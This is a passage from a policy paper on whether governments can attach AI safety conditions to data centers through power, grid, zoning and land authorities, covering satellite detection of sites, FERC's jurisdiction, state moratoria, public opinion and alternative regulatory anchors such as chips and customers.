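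Lowering the power threshold would quickly increase the number of data centers regulators have to oversee. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, at least seven times as many as draw more than 10 MW. A developer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several sites.

### Using power as evidence

Electricity use can also help a government find undeclared data centers. Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors.

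Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count each cooling unit's fans, measure its size, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the power of the hardware inside, then combine the power with the likely chip types to estimate computing speed. For a Google building in Omaha, the method's estimate of cooling capacity was within 1 percent of the figure in a permit document.

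Local permits provide details that the satellite images don't show. Backup generators need air quality permits, and the applications often include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints. At Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources for each building's power, including cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

These estimates can still be wrong. Epoch AI first misidentified the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI is also unsure how much it has missed, since the sites it has found could hold 30 to 79 percent of the world's AI compute.

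Images are most useful for checking what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, where officials had offered permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

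Activity inside a finished building is much harder to see. Two buildings at Abilene looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that they did not start operating until May. It based this mainly on an April statement by Oracle, which owns the chips, that only 200 MW was running. Infrared images can help. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) shows one of a Texas data center with its cooling systems running. But the site belongs to a bitcoin miner, and the heat from mining looks much like the heat from training a model.

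Small sites are hard to find at all. Koopmanschap and Barten work through what an observer would see at three sizes:

| Computing power, in Nvidia H100s | Power | What an observer sees | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, odd on a small building | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 40 years |

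The last column again assumes 40 percent utilisation. Today, a site small enough to be mistaken for a hotel could not train a model using 10²⁶ operations in any useful time. If the operations needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, a 1 MW site could train one in about five months by late 2028, without any new chips.

The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the classifier was looking for sites that nobody had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

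Electricity records do not reliably identify data centers. Data centers, unlike offices, use nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. A site with its own gas plant may not appear in a utility's records. The host government can fill that gap with gas pipeline records and air permits, which foreign governments usually cannot demand.

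Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centers. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so officials could follow each chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think a closer search would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

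Land and power authorities could help with this work by letting inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with visits to suspicious sites. It also borrows from nuclear inspections the idea of having inspectors check a data center's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. A planning office that already receives the blueprints could pass them to the inspectors before construction starts.

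Barnett and colleagues rate regular inspections as technically ready, but chips that securely report their own location do not yet have working prototypes. Inspectors could count the chips on a first visit, but they would need the operator's records to learn what the chips had been computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking those records by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.

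## What the law lets grid, planning and land authorities require

Officials need the legal power to impose AI safety conditions, even on a developer who would accept them in exchange for a site. In the United States, many authorities share control of land and electricity, and lawmakers gave each one its powers for a particular purpose. An authority that uses them for another purpose will probably be sued.

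### Who controls what

A developer that wants to build a 300 MW data center in Ohio needs zoning approval from local planners and a state air permit for its backup generators. It buys electricity from a utility, and the state's utility commission approves the utility's prices and terms. The utility may need more capacity on the high-voltage lines that bring in power. PJM, a regional grid operator, manages those lines across all or part of 13 states, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves PJM's rules.

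| Authority | What it controls | Purpose of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and state commission | Electricity service to final users | Fair prices and reliable supply |
| FERC and regional grid operators | Interstate transmission and wholesale sales | Reasonable rates and a stable grid |
| State environmental and siting agencies | Power plants, air and water permits | Limiting pollution, meeting demand for power |
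| Cities and counties | Zoning and building permits | Keeping land uses compatible |
| Federal land agencies | Leases of federal land | Whatever Congress authorized for that land |

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides the regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity. States regulate retail sales, power plants and local lines. A data center uses the electricity it buys, so it is a retail customer.

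FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which it sent to PJM in June, applies this division to very large customers. FERC claims exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission, including the studies that show whether the lines can carry enough power for a new site. It leaves states to decide the terms of retail sales, who may sell to a data center, and where anyone may build one. The utility usually buys transmission on the data center's behalf, so any condition FERC wanted to impose on an AI developer would have to pass through the utility.

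FERC's authority also has gaps. Wholesale sales inside the main Texas grid fall outside it because they do not count as interstate commerce. Many city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives are largely exempt from its rate regulation. FERC did not require Cleveland's public power company, among others, to answer the June order.

### What FERC can ask for

In the 1970s, civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor to bar the utilities it regulated from discriminating in employment. The agency replied that it had no such power, and in 1976 the Supreme Court agreed. Congress had told the agency to act in the public interest, but the Court read that phrase in light of the law's purpose of ensuring plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices. The agency could consider discrimination only where it affected rates, for example if a utility tried to pass the cost of back pay on to its customers.

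Nearly the same argument applies to AI safety as to employment. A rule that utilities could connect only data centers whose owners test their models might serve the public, but it would have nothing to do with the price or supply of electricity. In the June order, FERC calls itself a "creature of statute" and cites a later Supreme Court ruling limiting its power over industry practices to those that directly affect rates.

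On 18 June FERC sent similar orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, giving each 60 days to justify its rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

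The hurry was due to rising demand, as PJM expects its peak load to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. FERC suggested that PJM charge a non-refundable application fee and require financial commitments that rise at each stage. Applicants would also have to disclose similar requests for the same project and describe how the site will use power. These requirements all have a grid purpose, such as deterring speculative requests, which clog the queue and can lead utilities to build lines that nobody uses.

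Some rules that an AI regulator might want would also fit within grid authorities' powers. Thousands of chips training one model can raise and lower their power use together, which strains the grid, so a grid operator could require the data center's owner to smooth those swings with batteries. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centers in northern Virginia dropped off the grid almost simultaneously after a fault on a power line. A hacker who controlled a large site's power systems could deliberately cause a similar drop. FERC could probably justify security rules for those systems on grounds of reliability. It would have a much weaker case for rules protecting model weights, because thieves can copy a model without disturbing the grid.

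Grid rules could also produce useful records. PJM's summer plan for large customers included a registry, and PJM (2026) set the threshold at 50 MW of peak demand at a single site. An AI agency could use such a list to decide where to send inspectors, if the law let grid operators share it. But the threshold is high enough that a site just below it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks, on the assumptions of the previous section.

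New conditions would probably not apply to developers that already have power agreements. FERC told PJM that its reforms should apply to future arrangements, with time for companies to finish agreements that were nearly complete. Exempting existing agreements reassures investors who fear that a government will change the terms after they have built, but it would also let the sites most likely to train the next few frontier models keep their old terms.

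### Treating AI users differently

The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination. A utility can treat customers differently, but only for reasons that matter to the service it provides.

In June, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules were unfair, partly because they had no separate category for very large customers. It suggested a definition covering new commercial or industrial customers that have a peak load of at least 50 MW at one site, connect at more than 69 kilovolts and do not share a connection with a power plant. Commenters had proposed thresholds from 20 to 100 MW. FERC reasoned that large customers use more energy, cluster in the same places and can cause fluctuations in voltage and frequency.

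The definition does not mention AI, so a steel mill could qualify. Suppose a bank and an AI developer each want 100 MW in the same county. If the bank's servers run steadily while the developer's chips swing between full and partial power, the operator has a good reason to require batteries only from the developer. It has no such reason to require the developer to test its models, because the load on the lines and power plants is the same whether or not the developer does.

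State utility law generally contains a similar ban, but states have found ways to single out data centers without violating it. In Ohio, AEP's minimum payments apply only to data centers. They have an ordinary utility justification, because without them other customers would pay for lines built for data centers that never opened.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

In October, FERC applied these limits strictly to a PJM proposal for connecting data centers before there were enough power plants to serve them. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented the plan as protection for households and existing customers during extreme heat or cold. New large customers that had not arranged their own supply would have to cut their use first.

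If a campus that already uses 200 MW grows to 350 MW after 1 June 2027, the additional 150 MW would count as new. If the owner contracted for new power plants to cover 100 MW of that, the other 50 MW could be cut during a shortage, unless PJM covered it through a separate emergency purchase of power plants.

To respect the states' role, PJM would have assigned cuts to whole zones and left states and local electricity distributors to decide which customers lost power, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. According to American Public Power Association coverage of the plan, PJM also has no jurisdiction to allocate retail costs to individual data centers, so states would have to do it.

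FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). A data center could object that the plan treated new demand worse than identical existing demand. The plan also exempted customers in areas where the utility secures its own power plants instead of buying through PJM's market (PJM, 2026), so identical data centers on either side of a utility boundary could have faced different rules.

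FERC's rejection of PJM's plan to cut power to data centers left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). FERC had already denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor sought to establish PJM's authority to turn large customers away, according to RTO Insider. FERC said it was dealing with the issues in other cases.

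FERC rejected PJM's plan even though it had a pressing grid purpose and left the choice of customers to the states. A rule that cut off data centers with untested models would have no grid purpose and would interfere much more with how customers use their electricity. Someone who wants AI conditions on American grid connections should therefore look to state legislatures or Congress.

The grid operators submitted new proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own supply, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had suggested in June that transmission studies for large customers should take 60 to 90 days. The difference in timing matters more to developers than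 most conditions would, because delays are so expensive for them.

The White House can urge FERC to act but cannot write its rules. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used his power to propose rules to FERC, asking it to standardize connections for large customers. FERC agreed that the problem was urgent but chose to send each operator its own order. It says the orders are meant to get power to large users faster while protecting other customers. A president who wanted the rules to require AI testing could have the Secretary propose it, but FERC would still have to find authority for it in the Federal Power Act.

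### Where one government controls the grid

Texas's 2025 law on cutting off very large users in a shortage does part of what PJM attempted. FERC does not set the terms of service on the main Texas grid, so the state did not need FERC's approval. The Texas legislature controls the transmission rules, the retail market and the siting of power plants, which gives it more complete powers over data centers than any other state government has.

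Ireland's energy regulator has also adopted a rule on generation and storage for new data centers that resembles PJM's bring-your-own-supply rule, which FERC rejected. It is the country's only energy regulator, so nobody could object that it was taking over a state's job. But European Union law requires fair access to the grid, so a condition about AI would be harder to defend there than one about electricity supply.

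American state legislatures outside Texas also have more freedom than FERC. A state has general power to protect its residents' health and safety, and it doesn't need to show an effect on electricity to use that power. Its legislature could require model testing at every large data center in the state. It could also give this task to the utility commission, which would normally need a new law to take it on. The Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another, but a rule about models trained inside the state is legally safer than one that applies to a company's activities nationwide.

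### Local planners

Cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state. In Virginia, they have only the powers the legislature has granted them. Zoning boards decide whether a building suits its surroundings, so they can limit its height, its noise and how close it stands to houses.

Planning authorities have less reason to regulate what an occupant does inside a data center. Neighbors hear the same cooling fans whether it trains an AI model or processes credit card payments. A county could reasonably treat AI sites as a separate land use if they needed more generators or larger substations than other data centers. The dangers that worry AI regulators, such as someone using a stolen model to design a weapon, have no particular connection to the surrounding land.

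Similarly, the Supreme Court has ruled that a condition on a building permit must address the harm that would justify refusing the permit. The 1987 case involved a California couple who wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The state would allow it only if they let the public walk across their beach. California argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, but the Court ruled that a path along the beach did nothing to solve that problem.

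This doctrine applies when the government demands property, such as land or money, so it might not cover a requirement to test models. It would be more relevant if a county demanded free computing time or a payment to an AI safety fund. A developer facing a testing requirement would more likely argue that the county had no power to impose it.

Counties can sometimes get by agreement what they cannot demand. Developers often offer roads, parks or payments when they ask for a rezoning, and a developer could also offer outside audits of its AI models. A county planning office would have trouble judging the quality of the audits, but it could make the developer file them with a state or federal agency able to judge them.

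### New York's halt

In July 2026 New York became the first state to announce a halt on new large data centers, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state permitting for up to a year while regulators write standards for environmental impact, energy demand and water use. Her stated reasons were utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, none of which concerns what AI models can do.

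A governor can tell state agencies how to use powers they already have, so the order could take effect at once. Adding model testing to those agencies' permits would probably have required a new law.

The legislature had already passed its own moratorium bill, but Hochul's office said it was complicated and needed more work. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December. Supporters of the bill, which would regulate data centers strictly, say Hochul's order is too weak. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

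New York had not attracted the very largest data centers, so its halt provides little evidence about how frontier developers would respond to one. The halt does show that a state can pause a whole class of buildings while it decides what to require of them.

### If Congress overrides state AI laws

Hochul's reasons could matter in court if Congress overrides state laws on AI model development, as the draft Great American AI Act would have done. A state rule that made model testing a condition of a building permit, or any other permit, would probably count as such a law, but a halt to protect water supplies and household electricity bills probably would not.

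A nuclear power case shows how a court might distinguish a state's economic rules from safety rules that only the federal government can make. Federal law gives the national government control over radiation safety. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until federal officials had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities argued that the law's real purpose was safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted California's explanation that plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers with the cost. The Court said a ban based on radiation safety would have been invalid.

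By analogy, a state could halt data centers because of their cost to other electricity customers, even if Congress had reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government. Its legislators would have to be careful about what they said the law was for. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and three justices argued that judges should not search for hidden motives in state laws at all. If that view prevailed, a state worried about AI could use its ordinary powers over land with less fear that a court would examine its reasons.

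A halt justified by grid costs would slow AI development in the state but could not make any developer safer. If the state then offered to lift the halt in return for model tests, it would undermine its own defense.

### Halting construction until Congress acts

Most of these limits come from the laws that created the agencies, and Congress can change those laws. Under the Sanders bill, Congress itself would halt AI data centers nationwide, partly for AI safety reasons.

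| Measure | Power it uses | What it asks about AI models | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | State permits | Nothing | The end of the pause, after at most a year |
| Sanders bill | Congress's power over commerce | A law requiring federal approval before release | A law that expressly ends the halt |
| Biden's 2025 order | Leases of federal land | Evaluations and security for model weights | Revocation by a president, as happened in 2025 |

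The bill identifies an AI data center in two ways. The first test requires more than 20 MW combined with liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. The second covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," with no minimum size. The U.S. Senate text does not define "at scale," so the bill might apply to sites well under 20 MW. The first test would also cover some machines built for other work, such as the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is liquid-cooled and draws more than 20 MW, largely for scientific simulations.

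The halt would apply to upgrades as well as new buildings. It is unclear from the bill whether replacing old chips counts as an upgrade. If it does, existing sites would be limited to their current computing power, whereas a ban on new buildings alone would let owners keep installing faster chips. Data centers already running could continue to train models, however dangerous, with no new tests.

Developers can meet most permit conditions themselves. Under the halt, however, even a developer that tested every model perfectly could not build until Congress had passed the required laws. Those laws would have to provide for approval of AI products, prevent job losses caused by AI, share the wealth that AI companies generate, let affected communities reject a data center, and bar government subsidies for data centers. The halt would therefore put pressure mainly on Congress, and AI companies would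 have the money and motive to lobby for ending it. They might well lobby for repeal rather than for the required laws.

The bill would let the Energy Department issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to owners that did not comply. The department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips, the models the owner trains or the owner's security against theft, and an inspector checking noise levels would have no duty to ask about them. Adding these topics would be a small change to the bill and would make the inspections useful for AI oversight.

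The export ban would take effect on the day the bill became law, and would also cover resale within countries that lacked comparable laws. Read literally, the bill would require a country to have a system for approving AI models, and might also require comparable rules on union jobs, subsidies and sharing AI wealth. Few if any American allies would qualify. The United States would not meet the standard either until Congress passed the laws. A narrower ban, tied only to model testing, would set a condition that other governments could realistically meet.

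### The government as landlord

A government that owns the land can set conditions that a regulator cannot. The Constitution gives Congress broad power over federal property, and the laws under which agencies lease it often give them considerable choice over tenants and terms. An agency that wants a tenant to test its models for safety does not have to show that the testing affects electricity prices.

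Biden's order of January 2025 relied on the federal government's power to set terms when it leases its land. The order's requirements on security and model evaluation would be hard to fit into FERC's mandate or a county's zoning code. The security terms applied only to the extent the law allowed, because a president cannot give an agency leasing powers that Congress has withheld.

The same reasoning supports conditions on other benefits that a company is free to refuse, such as a state tax break or the federal help with power plants that the Institute for Progress proposes. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt its opposition to prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. A lease could probably require a developer to admit outside evaluators, but probably could not require it to make its models express the government's political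 opinions.

A landlord's power covers only its own land, so developers could still build elsewhere under the ordinary rules. The handful of sites that Biden's order envisaged could have hosted some of the largest clusters but only a small part of the industry. A site on federal land also needs a power supply and any approvals required for it.

The order lasted about six months before Trump revoked it. A signed lease is harder to undo than an executive order, because both sides have agreed to its terms. A developer that had signed one in spring 2025 would still have owed the evaluations after the revocation, unless the new administration released it or stopped asking for them.

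## Which governments would use this power, and how other anchors compare

Some governments could lawfully attach AI safety conditions to land or electricity, most easily where they own the land or where a legislature writes the condition into law. Premise 6 also requires that they want to do so. Most officials who approve data centers answer to local voters, who live with the noise and higher electricity bills but would share the harm from a dangerous AI model with the rest of the world.

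### What a county stands to gain

Suppose that strict inspections at one data center would reduce the expected worldwide harm from AI by $1 billion, and that this harm would otherwise fall evenly on the world's 8 billion people.

| Who decides | People | Their share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A county | 400,000 | $50,000 |
| A state or small country | 10 million | $1.25 million |
| The United States | 340 million | $42 million |
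| The ten countries in the Carnegie model | 2.1 billion | $260 million |

Losing one large project would cost the county far more than $50,000 in tax revenue, so it has little reason to insist on inspections. The US government has more reason, but even it would count only about 4 percent of the benefit. But people care about strangers, and voters might want their county to regulate AI even if the county gained little.

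### What residents ask for

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant there, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Asked why they opposed data centers, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, mainly water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the few remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

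Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the land-use fights as a proxy for public anxiety about AI. Surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) count against this. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share of Americans who think the government has done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 percent. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than nonusers to expect it to harm the country (29 against 54 percent), but almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60 against 64 percent). If people opposed data centers mainly because they feared AI, the two groups should have differed about as much in their opposition as in their fear.

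Most Americans want more AI regulation, and most don't want a data center nearby, but few seem to connect the two. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Of the 50 such measures planned for the year, 24 were bans or pauses, 10 were advisory votes, 9 concerned particular projects, and 7 set rules for approval, such as requiring developers to post financial guarantees. Most came from residents' petitions.

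Many of the bans apply to data centers with peak demand above 25 MW, close to a threshold that an AI regulator might choose. But a town that bans large data centers has nothing left to offer a developer in return for testing its models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a Wisconsin measure that would leave more room to bargain. It requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million, so they could refuse approval until the developer agreed to conditions.

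Money might satisfy many opponents. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who opposed a local data center, or had no opinion, how much money it would take to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, although some people refused any amount. Paying that to 5,000 neighbors would cost a developer $50 million, about 1 percent of the price of a 100 MW site.

### How much local halts achieve

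American communities have adopted more than 300 data center bans and pauses since 2023, most of them in 2026, to reassess their policies and negotiate benefits, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

Estimates of how much local opposition holds up data centers differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online in 2027. Brookings cites a count by Data Center Watch in which local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Both could be right, since opponents can stop a project without a ban,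 for example by persuading a council to refuse a rezoning.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that campaigns against data centers do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead. Well-funded projects tend to win. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build. If this pattern is general, local authorities have the least power over the companies that train frontier models.

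Local rules can also shift projects to the next county. The AI Now Institute favors local pauses but warns that they may push development into neighboring areas with weaker protections, so it also recommends statewide pauses. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that bans cluster around cities, while more of the new facilities are going to rural areas.

Some local officials could not write sensible conditions on a company's AI models because developers often apply through subsidiaries or shell companies, which can hide who will use the building. AI Now reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed agreements to keep details secret from the public.

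States have more power, but their pauses have had gaps. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data center approvals that could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). In September, ahead of the November election, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after the first order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, 2026).

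The Texas pause matters more than New York's because many developers would go to Texas to avoid restrictions elsewhere. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that a few state bans would not slow AI, since a data center in Texas works as well as one in New York, but that a halt in nearly every state would cut off the main source of American economic growth. A federal government that believed this would be reluctant to risk projects by attaching AI conditions to them.

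### The argument that data centers are a distraction

Schneier and Sanders support local campaigns but think the focus on data centers hides a larger problem, the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data center infrastructure this year. The market for business software is about twice that size, and AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, so they can withstand losing many of their proposed sites. Schneier and Sanders suspect the companies would rather argue about how fast they can build than about how schools and hospitals should use their products.

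The essay offers little evidence that one debate crowds out the other. In the Annenberg surveys, support for regulating AI did not fall as opposition to data centers grew. Its argument does apply to towns that spend their bargaining power on roads, parks and noise limits, which leave a company's other conduct unchanged. A condition on how the company develops AI would avoid that problem, but Schneier and Sanders might not welcome model testing, because they regard much of the industry's talk of AI safety as marketing. They would prefer state regulation of AI, taxes on AI computation, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems under public control.

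### Regulation as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government and a company take turns. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies or evades. The government then tolerates the evasion or enforces harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its residents. Finally, the company can leave the market. The game can end in four ways:

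- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm, because enforcement costs too much, or because companies have captured it.
- Companies comply and adapt their products.
- Some companies comply and others evade, because the government lacks the skill or the will to stop them.
- Companies withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China.

Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in a country, and a new rule on training there would cost it $30 million a year. Training abroad instead would cost an extra $10 million a year. If the developer expects the government to allow this move, it trains abroad and saves $20 million. If it expects the government to extend the rule to every model sold in the country, it complies at once, because training abroad would leave it paying the cost of the rule plus the extra $10 million. If it earned only $20 million there, it would stop selling there.

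A county cannot respond when a company avoids its rule by building elsewhere, because it has no market to close to that company. A national government can respond, but only by adding a second anchor, such as sales.

Lancieri and colleagues also describe four possible outcomes for the world:

- Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion.
- They harmonise their rules.
- One powerful government's rules spread, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them.
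- Countries split into separate regimes that need separate products.

The forecast is "strategic fragmentation," in which countries insist on their own rules on the issues they care about most, including compute infrastructure, and cooperate selectively on others. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that clubs of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules, although the stakes will cause them to diverge.

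A country that depends on the companies it regulates is easy to capture. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which prevented enforcement of European privacy law. A country that gets much of its investment from data centers might be just as lenient with the companies that own them.

### Whether companies would really leave

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments have been too quick to believe that safety rules drive companies away. OpenAI told the British government that developers choose where to train partly based on how easy it is to comply. In a survey of British technology founders, 43 percent were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri replies, following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that Europe lags in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules,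 restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets.

Abiri also points to companies that did well under regulation. Companies that tested products in a scheme run by Britain's financial regulator raised 15 percent more money. China's rules on generative AI delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but Chinese developers still closed most of the gap with American ones. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that American banking reforms cost banks over $50 billion a year.

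Most of this evidence is about whether regulated companies thrive, and little is about where they build. Companies in the British scheme may have been unusually promising to begin with, and Baidu could hardly have left China. A company that rejects a country's privacy law also risks losing its customers there, while one that avoids a rule on data center sites by building elsewhere can keep them. Abiri's case is therefore stronger for rules on developers and sales than for rules on sites.

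Lancieri and colleagues are right that companies exploit differences between countries, but companies often threaten to leave over something other than safety rules. In 2025, Anthropic warned the US government that a shortage of energy might force American developers to relocate overseas. That fits the Carnegie model, in which opening a 100 MW site six months late costs over four times as much as twelve years of outside auditors.

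### Hosts, countries without data centers, and a coalition

The governments most eager for AI investment are the least inclined to attach conditions to it. The Gulf states are competing for data centers and have offered to give up some of their legal control over them. Abiri describes a widespread belief in the United States that the country must sacrifice safety oversight to stay ahead of China. Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration has signaled it would override state objections and use federal land to build faster.

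Most countries have no large AI data centers, so they have no sites to regulate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the term "Compute South" for countries that have to rent AI chips from a few rich ones. People in the Compute South could still be harmed by a dangerous model.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies coordinate, and that they offer developers faster approval in return for commitments. The Carnegie figures show why coordination helps. Suppose every member required the auditors and three-month security review that would cost a 100 MW site $262 million. Developers would gain nothing by moving from one member to another, so only countries outside the coalition could undercut it. If the Emirates stayed out, the result would depend on the war:

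| Scenario | Emirati site compared with an American one | Where the developer builds |
|---|---|---|
| No war | $350 million better | The Emirates, even without conditions |
| Short war | $170 million worse | The Emirates, because the conditions cost $262 million |
| Prolonged war | $780 million worse | The United States |

If members also approved projects three months faster, developers would recover about $178 million, and the short-war project would stay in the United States. If the US government acted alone, it could impose less on developers, even in a prolonged war, because they could build in Canada, Finland or India instead.

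Each member would still be tempted to quietly waive the conditions to attract more projects. The United States could discourage this by withholding chips, but only if it wanted the conditions itself.

### Five anchors compared

Since few host governments want to use land and power in this way, it matters how much the other anchors could do.

| Anchor | How a developer can escape | What it reaches | Who controls it | Cost to bystanders |
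|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and land | Build or rent abroad | Large training runs and security on the site | Host governments, often local ones | Ordinary data centers face paperwork or delay |
| Chips | Smuggle chips, or use those already sold | Any large cluster, but not what it computes | The United States and a few chip-making countries | Some countries and universities go without |
| Cloud providers | Buy its own chips, or rent from a foreign provider | Developers who rent | Mostly the United States | Customers lose some privacy |
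| Developers | Move the headquarters | Training, security and release, anywhere in the world | Mostly the United States and China | Small companies, if the threshold is low |
| Customers | Give up the market | Models on sale, but not secret or stolen ones | Any country with enough customers | Users pay more or lose a product |

A rule on developers covers the most conduct, because it can apply to a company wherever it trains its models. Its political weakness is that if the one or two governments that matter decline to regulate, nobody else can do so in their place.

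Chips are the hardest anchor for developers to replace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. A "Secure Chips Agreement," modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop exports to countries without approved AI regulation. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the plan would matter less if developers needed fewer chips for each new model.

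Chip controls would also deny computing power to countries that had done nothing dangerous but had no AI regulator. A poor country might lose access because it could not afford a regulator.

### Charging customers

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, an example of a customer anchor. Tokens are the word fragments that AI models read and write, and companies usually charge for them. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that billed $1 for a model's work would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer used the model. Only sales to final users would be taxed, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt.

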